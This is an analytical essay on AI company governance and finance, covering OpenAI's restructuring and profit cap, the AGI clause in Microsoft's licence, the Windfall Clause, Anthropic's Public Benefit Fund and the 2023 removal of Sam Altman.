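| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group |
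|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | about 27% |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% |

Microsoft (2025) valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion and said the stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. According to The Decoder, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits. Microsoft accepted a smaller share of the profits in exchange for removing the limit on how much it could receive.

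The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain shares later on terms set in advance. The Foundation gets shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price is above that level when the warrant expires. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year. Starting from $500 billion, it would make the company worth about $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI issued new shares in the meantime.

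OpenAI described the extra shares as "significant" but did not publish the number. The Information, a technology news site that Obsolete cites, reported that at a valuation of $5 trillion the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times on a later tax filing, reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. If those rights are the warrant, it was initially worth about a fifth as much as the Foundation's ordinary shares.

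The Foundation's percentage will fall when OpenAI sells new shares to others. By July 2026 Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment and held roughly 5% of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. If all of Amazon's shares were newly issued, that purchase alone would reduce the Foundation's stake from 26% to 24.7%. Raising money also shrank the nonprofit's claim under the earlier capped-profit structure, because each new investor's capped claim ranked ahead of it. Raising $50 billion at a cap of five times would have put another $250 billion ahead of the nonprofit.

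### Comparing the old claim with the new shares

Let V be everything OpenAI ever pays out to those with a financial claim on it, and let C be the sum of all the capped claims. Under the cap, the nonprofit received V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. With 26% of the ordinary shares, and leaving aside the warrant and dilution, it receives 0.26V. The old claim is worth more when

V − C > 0.26V, which means V > C/0.74.

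If C is $300 billion, an invented figure, the two claims are equal when V is about $405 billion. In billions of dollars:

| Total payouts (V) | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 26 |
| 300 | 0 | 78 |
| 405 | 105 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 260 |
| 5,000 | 4,700 | 1,300 |

Below $405 billion, the Foundation does better with ordinary shares. If OpenAI disappoints, they may still give it something when it would have received nothing under the cap. Above $405 billion, the Foundation loses 74 cents of every additional dollar compared with the cap. The warrant would apply in the last row, but even an extra $900 billion would leave the Foundation with less than half of what it would have received under the cap.

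Nobody knows V in advance, and this uncertainty makes the old claim more valuable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that OpenAI pays out $100 billion and a 10% chance that it pays out $2 trillion. Under the old claim, the nonprofit would collect $1.7 trillion in the successful case and nothing otherwise. That is worth $170 billion on average, even though the average payout, $290 billion, is less than C. A 26% share would be worth only about $75 billion on average.

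The example also shows how two objections could both be right, that the cap was too high to bind and that removing it gave away the charity's most valuable asset. Even if investors will probably never reach a cap, the right to profits above it can be worth a great deal if those profits are large enough in the few outcomes where they do.

The critics' estimates of the loss depend on what they assume about V and C. Mowshowitz cites the financial columnist Matt Levine, who had put C, the total of the capped claims, at about $272 billion. With that figure, the nonprofit's old claim is worth more than its shares once total payouts exceed about $368 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and plausibly more than $500 billion. Under the formula, those losses correspond to total payouts of about $705 billion and $1.04 trillion, which are reasonable amounts for a company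 that was then considering a stock market listing at $1 trillion. But he also thinks that Levine's figure was too low and that money raised since should be included. Both corrections would raise C and so reduce the loss.

Lovely also considers a more extreme case, using assumptions from Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, that would make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. If investors' total returns were capped at $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received 99% of that value, compared with 26%, or about $8 trillion, with ordinary shares. Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly" but still thinks most of OpenAI's expected profit comes from scenarios where it makes more than $1 trillion.

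The reported 20% rule could change this result. If it applied to all the capped claims and OpenAI had paid none of them, C would grow from $300 billion to about $750 billion after five increases, and the two claims would be equal if V were about $1 trillion. After ten increases, C would be $1.86 trillion, and the claims would be equal if V were about $2.5 trillion. The October 2025 exchange might then have cost the nonprofit much less than critics of the exchange say, but only because the nonprofit had already given up much of its claim by letting the caps rise.

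Timing also matters, because the nonprofit was last in the order of payment. In the table's $1 trillion row, suppose OpenAI pays the first $300 billion ten years from now on average and the other $700 billion after twenty. At a discount rate of 10%, the nonprofit's old residual claim is worth $104 billion today and its new 26% share is worth $57 billion. The old claim is therefore 1.8 times as valuable as the new one, compared with 2.7 times without discounting.

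Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, made a related point in the company's favour in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). He wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. The nonprofit had begun 2025 with about $14 million. Money spent before AGI arrives might do more good than a larger sum afterwards, particularly if it reduces the risks of building AGI, and the cap gave the nonprofit nothing to spend before then. However, the nonprofit awarded only about $41 million in grants in 2025.

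OpenAI can also argue that the new structure will make the whole company larger. If V would have been $1 trillion under the cap, it would have to reach about $2.7 trillion without the cap for the nonprofit to be no worse off. Removing the cap may have helped OpenAI raise money, but it seems unlikely to account for an increase that large.

Some critics also based their case on the value of control. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a transaction at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares, partly because control alone was worth 20% to 40% of the business. This argument is weaker than the one about the residual claim, because the Foundation kept some control and can still appoint and replace the company's directors.

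The formula does not cover the technology itself. Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that OpenAI was also abandoning a commitment that AGI would belong exclusively to the nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. It argued that this change and the end of the caps would together transfer potentially extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. The Foundation did obtain a right of access to the company's research and models, which is much less than exclusive ownership.

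### The exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence

A cap on investors' returns would not have stopped Microsoft from profiting from AGI through its own software and computing services, because revenue from products built on OpenAI's models was not a return on its investment. The licence therefore needed its own limit. In July 2019 OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to, and would refuse if doing so was contrary to the mission.

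The nonprofit's board decided whether and when OpenAI had attained AGI. A decision that it had would have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable technology OpenAI ever produced. In 2023 Levine imagined OpenAI building a benevolent superintelligence, after which the board pays the investors their capped return, ends their involvement and goes back to running the company for humanity. In this scenario the investors are furious but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to the terms.

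By then Microsoft had negotiated a narrower definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a December 2024 report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors.

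This definition is very different from the one in the Charter. A system could outperform humans at most economically valuable work but earn only modest profits if competitors sold something similar cheaply, while a much less capable system could earn $100 billion if enough businesses depended on it. The new definition tied the limit on Microsoft's licence to the limit on investors' returns, so Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay the early investors in full.

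A sum of money is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, but the agreement referred to systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, so somebody still had to predict what a new system would earn. OpenAI was far from making $100 billion. In October 2025, Obsolete put OpenAI's projected cash burn through 2029 at $115 billion.

The clause still gave OpenAI some bargaining power. TechRadar described it as a vague trigger that only OpenAI could use and that could end Microsoft's access to future models. Windows Central mentioned claims that OpenAI was planning to declare AGI early, based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, so that it could cut ties with Microsoft. If OpenAI did consider this, it would have been using a safeguard for humanity to improve its position in a commercial dispute.

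OpenAI's board never declared AGI, and doing so would have risked a conflict with Microsoft, its largest backer, which ran the data centres OpenAI relied on. From 2025, Microsoft could also block the restructuring that OpenAI wanted. It would have had strong reasons to contest a declaration in court. The power to declare AGI was probably most useful as a threat, and the companies negotiated it away in two stages.

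In October 2025, as part of the deal that secured Microsoft's support for the recapitalisation, the companies agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The panel attracted the most attention, but the change to Microsoft's rights did more to end the original limit. Those rights to models and products would now run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI had therefore agreed to license AGI six months before commentators declared the clause dead.

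Only commercial consequences remained. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to selling access to OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. A positive finding would therefore benefit OpenAI financially at Microsoft's expense, which is a good reason to give the decision to outsiders. The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but it gave the public no comparable protection because it could act only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI.

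On 27 February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced an amended agreement. Microsoft (2026) said that its licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from those words that the AGI clause had ended, and the technology news site The Verge reached the same conclusion. Because the licence is no longer exclusive and the payments follow a fixed schedule, a finding that OpenAI had built AGI would no longer affect any of the terms Microsoft announced.

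The amendment also introduced a cap on the total revenue that OpenAI has to share with Microsoft. Reuters, citing The Information, put the cap at $38 billion. It does not limit what Microsoft can earn from its shares in OpenAI.

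## The Windfall Clause and the share pledges that came later

The Windfall Clause was a proposal for any AI developer, whereas OpenAI's profit cap applied only to OpenAI and the investors who signed its contracts. A company that signed the clause would promise to give away part of its profits in any year when they reached a large enough fraction of world economic output. The clause did not limit what investors could earn.

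The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which proposed a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom suggested that a company could act on the principle cheaply by promising to share out any annual profits above some very high level, such as a trillion dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues, at the Oxford institute Bostrom directed, turned this suggestion into a schedule of payments and supported it with a legal analysis.

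### The payment schedule

O'Keefe and colleagues measure a firm's profits before income tax against gross world product, the total output of every country in a year, and use 1% of that total as a rough threshold for a windfall. A threshold in dollars would go out of date if AI made the world economy several times larger, because a profit that looks enormous today might then be ordinary.

Their illustrative schedule works like income tax bands, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its band:

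| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in that band given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm earning 2% of world output owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%:

(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.209% of gross world product.

A firm whose profits equal 2% of gross world product owes 10.45% of those profits under the clause. If gross world product is $120 trillion, a round figure close to its present size, the firm earns $2.4 trillion and gives away about $251 billion. For profits between 1% and 10% of gross world product, a firm earning p% of gross world product owes (0.2p − 0.191)% of gross world product.

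Because each higher rate applies only to profits above its threshold, a firm always keeps more by earning more. The 20% rate is slightly below the usual corporate tax rates, so a firm with windfall profits would in effect pay a second tax. The 1% rate matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It also has a legal purpose, because a firm that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. The organisations distributing the money can also practise while the sums are small.

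Under the schedule, a company would owe little even if its profits matched the highest in history. With profits of 1% of world output, or $1.2 trillion a year, it would owe $10.8 billion, which is 0.9% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm, past or present, whose profits had exceeded 1% of world output. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits above 0.1% of world output, and Apple's were about 0.06%.

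The specialist AI developers are still well short of the first payment. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which would mean profits of about $7.5 billion a year. The first payment is due only when annual profits exceed $120 billion, sixteen times that amount, and Anthropic would fall short even if all its revenue were profit. But its revenue had grown 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing. At that pace and the same margin, Anthropic would owe its first payment in about two years and pass the 1% threshold in about three and a half, though few companies of its size have grown that fast for that long.

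Developers inside larger companies are closer to the threshold. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, earned about $120 billion before tax in 2024, just above 0.1% of that year's world output of about $111 trillion. Under the illustrative schedule, Alphabet would have owed a payment of less than $100 million.

### Whether a company may sign

Delaware's courts apply the business judgment rule to corporate gifts, but they also require the gifts to be reasonable. They treat the tax code's ceiling on charitable deductions, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a helpful guide. A firm earning 2% of world output would already give away slightly more than 10%. As with Facebook's stock options, O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the relevant figure is the expected cost on the day of signing.

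The case law is thin but favourable. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case on the point, the parties disagreed about whether a company's gift to a museum was 7% or 15–17% of its net income. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right. No American court has struck down a corporate gift in the few modern challenges. Directors might lose the courts' deference if the money went to a nonprofit that employed them, so a signatory would be wise to choose recipients independent of its directors. The analysis assumes an ordinary corporation, but both Anthropic and OpenAI's business are now public benefit corporations, whose directors have more freedom to give up profit.

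O'Keefe and colleagues also looked at Chinese law, though they stressed that they were not experts in it. China's Company Law instructs companies to "bear social responsibilities". This is not enforceable, but it makes a legal objection to corporate giving less likely than in Delaware.

Companies have offered somewhat similar gifts before. In the 1960s and 1970s, a "5 percent club" of leading American firms gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity. Google announced before its 2004 stock market listing that it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and did so the following year. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made a fortune mining uranium in the Belgian Congo for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money.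 The governor turned it down because accepting would have drawn attention to how much the company had made.

Union Minière's motive is probably the best reason for an AI company to sign the clause. A firm earning a visible share of the world's income, perhaps during mass unemployment, would be an obvious target for special taxes or expropriation, particularly in foreign countries. A standing promise to share the money worldwide would give people in those countries a reason to leave the firm alone.

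The evidence for the other benefits is weaker. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Even if reputation caused the difference, those firms presumably earned their reputation by doing things people could see, and a promise that will probably never cost anything may impress recruits less.

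### When competing firms would join

A firm might also sign to make its rivals more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Paolo Bova and colleagues, adds a windfall clause to a mathematical model of a race to build transformative AI. In the model, firms gain from joining under a wide range of conditions and join more often when the race is more dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw if they later learn one another's capabilities. This last result is encouraging because a firm that discovers it is ahead has the most to gain from leaving.

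The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which firms cut safety precautions to improve their chance of winning, can also show how a clause might work. Suppose that each firm cares only about its own success, and that every firm has promised to give away a share x of the prize. Suppose also that a dollar the winner gives away is worth v dollars to each firm, because the firms care somewhat about what the money achieves. Winning safely is then worth 1 − x + vx to a firm, and a rival's safe win is worth vx instead of nothing. Balancing the gain from trimming safety against the added risk, as before, gives a safety level of

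s = μ(1 − x + vx) / (n(1 − x)), or total safety if that figure is above 1,

where n is the number of firms and μ is the maximum capability. If v = 0, the terms in x cancel and the clause has no effect on safety. Taking money from the winner does not make anybody more careful unless the losers value what it buys.

With two firms, μ = 1, and both x and v equal to one half, the results depend on who has signed. The payoffs are on a scale where winning safely without a clause is worth 1:

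| Firms that have signed | Chance of disaster | Payoff to a signatory | Payoff to a non-signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | – | 0.25 |
| One | 41% | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Both | 25% | 0.38 | – |

Each firm does better by signing only if it expects the other to sign; otherwise signing leaves it worse off. A firm that signs alone mostly helps its rival, which keeps everything if it wins and benefits from the signatory's gifts if it loses. With these invented numbers, the firms need to sign together or make each signature conditional on the other's. Even then, if a donated dollar is worth less than about 28 cents to them, both are worse off with a clause than without one, although the race is a little safer.

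A clause cannot have this effect unless each firm believes that the other will pay.

### Ways of not paying

The simplest way for a signatory to avoid paying would be to book its profits in another company. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the clause bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they arise. This closes a gap that many tax systems leave open. If the clause is a binding debt, it would also be unlawful for the signatory to pay the money out as dividends first, because a company may pay dividends only from what remains after its liabilities.

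A signatory might also sell its AI to a company that has not signed. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. The sale price counts as profit, so the clause would apply to it too, and shareholders would gain nothing by selling for $3 trillion or less. But the people who know how to build the technology can leave without a sale, and the company then receives no sale price, as happened when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

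Developers can also easily postpone profits. Accounting rules treat most research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, and a company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to spend what it earns. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A developer could become extremely valuable and powerful years before it reported a windfall.

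If a signatory refused to pay, somebody would have to sue. John Bridge argued in a 2022 essay, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, that the legal remedies for breaking the promise may be too weak. American courts generally order a party that breaches a contract to pay what it owed, perhaps with interest, rather than punish it, and they refuse to enforce penalties out of proportion to the loss. Unlike the buyer in Schelling's example, who would forfeit $5,000 for breaking his word, a company that withheld $251 billion might lose only the $251 billion, several years later and after every appeal, so it would risk little by refusing to pay.

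A clear formula helps somewhat, because a claim for a sum that anyone can calculate from published accounts is much easier to win than a claim for failing to benefit humanity. The company could also hand over security in advance, such as shares that an independent body holds until the debt is paid.

A signatory with windfall profits might still be too powerful to sue. Small early payments would help if they made compliance a habit, but they would be weak evidence of how a company would behave when the sums were a thousand times larger. The number of people entitled to sue may matter more. Under the proposal, the firm would sign contracts with "distributors", the bodies that pass the money on. A single distributor could settle for a fraction of the debt, much as Schelling's third person could accept a modest sum to cancel the bet. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that individuals might have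 a right to challenge how the distributors manage the money. Extending that right to claims against the company would make a quiet settlement harder.

### Taxation as the better tool

Governments can tax AI profits without companies' consent, and they have police and tax inspectors to collect the money. They could wait until the profits appear and set the rate when they know how large the profits are and who has lost work. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage would be lost if a windfall clause displaced later taxes.

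Their main reply is that taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. An American tax on an American company would do little for a Bangladeshi garment worker whose job the company's AI had taken, whereas money paid under a clause could go directly to her. They also think that the best charities do more good per dollar than governments do. *Democratising AI* (2023), which surveys ways of sharing control of AI and its profits, notes a concern that taxation might not be enough if a few laboratories monopolised the gains, and describes the clause as a middle way.

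The argument about foreigners is stronger because no existing government has both the power to tax the winning company and a duty to everyone in the world. But a private fund also lets the company influence who gets the money. O'Keefe and colleagues list such influence as a way to persuade firms to sign, alongside popular elections for some of the people who would distribute the funds. Voters may reasonably prefer that someone they can remove make all of those decisions.

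Public alternatives have since attracted more political attention than the clause. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in a range of long-term assets and could pay the returns to citizens, but OpenAI left open where the money would come from. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund in June.

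### What became of the proposal

No AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI had the closest ties to the idea. It helped fund the 2020 report, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI address as his contact, but the company relied on its own profit cap instead. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that they were "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt the clause, all things considered, and that they wanted to start a discussion.

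The report sketched three distribution systems, one of which it called the "Windfall Trust." The Future of Life Institute later backed a project of the same name, which works on how institutions could share AI's economic gains. That project addresses how to distribute the money rather than the clause's central problem, which is how to oblige a company to provide it.

One variant in the 2020 report resembles what companies did later. Instead of paying cash, a firm could promise to issue new shares to a nonprofit if its profits or market value passed a set level. O'Keefe and colleagues thought market value was an especially promising measure because managers can't push it down without upsetting shareholders. Under that measure, a company could owe money in a year when it made none, but it can hand over shares without needing cash. A nonprofit that already holds shares also doesn't have to sue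 for a payment every year. The OpenAI Foundation similarly has a right to extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before its stock market listing, Anthropic announced a share pledge of its own. According to *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026), the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value over a chosen baseline. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, the first 5% was worth about $48 billion (Pillai, *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, 2026).

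Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Its main example was workers whose jobs AI makes less secure. The company ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

Anthropic does not appear to have announced the result of a stockholder vote on the plan. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that approval was still pending three days after the plan's announcement. In mid-November, ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) still described the 5% as a pledge. If the plan needs only a majority of the general shareholder vote, Anthropic's seven co-founders can approve it themselves, because a company belonging to them has held 50.1% of that vote since the listing.

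Who owns the fund matters more. Anthropic set it up as a wholly owned limited liability company (LLC), which it said would let it adjust between different forms of giving. Anthropic's board therefore controls the fund, unless the company adopts rules that give somebody else a say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of that board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This gives people without a financial stake in the company some indirect influence over the fund, through choosing directors rather than managing the shares.

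Anthropic placed its own shares in a subsidiary LLC, which its stockholders own through Anthropic, so the commitment costs them nothing until the fund transfers the shares, or the proceeds of selling them, to someone else. Anthropic has published no schedule for these transfers. By comparison, an American private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, and a state attorney general can intervene if its managers misuse its assets.

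EconoTimes, citing the Associated Press, reported that LLCs have to disclose less than charitable foundations. Brian Mittendorf, accounting chair at Ohio State University, said that payments outside conventional charity could make the fund's public benefit harder to assess. Anthropic's case for flexibility has some merit, because American charities may struggle to make direct payments to broad groups such as displaced workers. But Anthropic could have had the same flexibility with an LLC controlled by independent trustees.

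### What the 2% steps could mean

Anthropic did not publish the baseline or explain how to count the 50% increases. Each step could be 50% above the previous one, so a baseline of 100 would give steps at 150, 225, 337.5 and so on. A company that grows tenfold would then pass five steps, since the fifth is at 7.6 times the baseline and the sixth is at 11.4 times. Alternatively, each step could add half of the original baseline, giving steps at 150, 200, 250 and so on. The same company would then reach eighteen steps.

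| Reading | Steps after tenfold growth | Fund's share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The board adds nothing | 0 | 5% |
| Each step is 50% above the previous one | 5 | 15% |
| Each step is 50% of the baseline | 18 | 41% |

The last two figures assume that each step adds two percentage points to the fund's holding. If Anthropic instead issues new shares equal to 2% of existing shares at each step, the figures are about 14% and 33%. All of these percentages would fall if Anthropic sold new shares to other investors or if the fund gave away some of its shares.

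The compounding version is more plausible. If the fund instead gained two full percentage points each time the company grew by half the baseline, it would own 99% of Anthropic by the time the company had grown 24.5 times, and the next step would take its stake past 100%. Anthropic probably did not intend that, although its wording allows it.

The baseline could matter as much as whether the steps compound. If the baseline is the May valuation of $965 billion, the first step comes at about $1.45 trillion. Anthropic's market value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, which would be enough for one step with compounding and two without. If the baseline is the value at the listing price, the company had not reached any step. Anthropic would also have to decide whether a brief peak counts.

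"The company's value" is ambiguous, because a company becomes more valuable when it raises money, even if each share is worth no more than before. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale alongside it. From a baseline of $965 billion, that cash alone would take the company about a quarter of the way to the first step. OpenAI's Foundation avoids this ambiguity because its extra shares depend on the share price.

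The fund has no right to more than 5%, because every addition is at the board's discretion. The public can use the formula to work out when to expect an addition, which may embarrass a board that makes none. Directors would face that decision when 2% of the company was worth the most. At ten times the May valuation, a single 2% addition would cost other stockholders $193 billion.

### Pledges by founders, employees and Elon Musk

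All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reported in June. EconoTimes describes the pledge as 80% of their equity holdings, which is probably almost the same thing for founders of a company this valuable. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that staff had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their donations.

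Anthropic says that these earlier pledges and the fund's first 5% together amount to roughly 20% of the company. About three-quarters of what it counts as committed to public benefit therefore lies outside the new fund. The founders and employees can presumably choose their own causes, so there is no common plan for spending the total.

The founders' pledge is closer to the Giving Pledge than to the binding Founders Pledge. It has no published deadline, and no charity appears to hold a contract for the shares. It may still be fairly reliable, since the seven founders are well known and would be embarrassed to keep the money. The pledge does not require them to give up control. They could donate most of their wealth and keep the special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote but has no claim on profits.

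Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, responded to Anthropic's announcement by promising to give one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" in 2027, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Pillai valued the promise at $10 billion. Musk's gift would give shares directly to the public, which Anthropic's fund might not do, but it excludes everyone outside the United States, and the number of shares would not increase if SpaceX became far more valuable. Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) cautioned that both plans might be less generous than they looked.

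### The clause and the pledges compared

The announced terms differ most in who could insist on payment:

| | Windfall Clause | Anthropic's fund | Founders' 80% pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Profits above 0.1% of world output | Stockholder approval for the first 5%; rises in company value for the rest | No published date or event |
| Whom it binds | The signatory and its subsidiaries | Anthropic for the first 5%, if approved; nobody for the rest | The seven founders, morally |
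| Who could enforce it | The distributors, in court | No outside party named | No outside party named |
| Who could change it | The signatory and the distributors together | Probably Anthropic's board | Each founder |

Anthropic's fund would provide far more than the Windfall Clause at any level of success a company has yet reached. Suppose Anthropic were worth $9.65 trillion, ten times its May valuation, and earned 4% of that, or $386 billion, in a year. With world output at $120 trillion, the clause would require it to give away about $2.7 billion. A 5% shareholding would represent $19 billion of the same profits before tax, and a 15% shareholding would represent $58 billion.

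The order reverses only when profits are extreme, which is the case O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for. It takes more than 5% of profits once they exceed about 1.3% of world output, or $1.5 trillion a year, and more than 15% once they exceed about 3.8%, or $4.6 trillion. If Anthropic's board approved every addition, the fund would grow with the company and might provide more than the clause even at those profits, but the clause would not depend on the board's consent.

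According to EconoTimes, Anthropic promised in October to publish a public benefit report and more details of how it would run the fund and which valuations would count. The company could bring the pledge much closer to a commitment device by irrevocably transferring the first 5% to an independent body and giving that body a contractual right to each later 2%. The body could then sue if the board withheld shares. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come if public benefit becomes costly, ABC News reported. Under the terms announced so far, Anthropic's directors would decide how much of that cost to accept.

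## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival and its cap on investors' returns both depended on the nonprofit's board, which could interpret the promise and agree to raise the cap. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

### The board's legal power

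The charity controlled the operating company, OpenAI LLC, through another company that it owned, as Parr explains in *You Can Separate a For-Profit Company From a Nonprofit*. Employees and most investors held their interests in a limited partnership, which owned most of OpenAI LLC. Microsoft owned a minority stake in OpenAI LLC, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia law blog.

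Everyone who invested in the partnership agreed that the charity's board would govern it and that it would serve the charity's purposes. The operating company advised its investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The directors owed their duty to the charity's mission, not to investors.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year, leaving Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors who held no equity in OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever had vested shares worth $4 billion, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against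 OpenAI* (Heath, 2026).

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. Four votes were enough on a board of six, but would not have been on a board of nine. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In his deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he testified that it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

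### Five days in November

The other directors told Altman of his dismissal on a video call at about noon on Friday 17 November. They had voted 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). In its statement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. The statement emphasised the directors' duty to the mission but gave no example of this lack of candour. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. They expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours. Three senior researchers followed him.

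Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know about the decision beforehand. He later testified that somebody should have contacted him because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, according to *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* (Courthouse News). *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that by Saturday Nadella had asked Microsoft's lawyers to prepare the paperwork for a new company to employ people leaving OpenAI.

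OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her reply makes sense given that the directors' duty was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to keep the company alive. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

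That weekend the board also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that on a call, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the merger and testified that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly denied making the call happen and said he was wrong about the other directors' support. At the trial, however, she described an arrangement with Anthropic as "an option worth considering", according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto, 2026). The plan resembled the stop-and-assist promise, but the directors were trying to replace OpenAI's leadership, not to help a rival closer to AGI.

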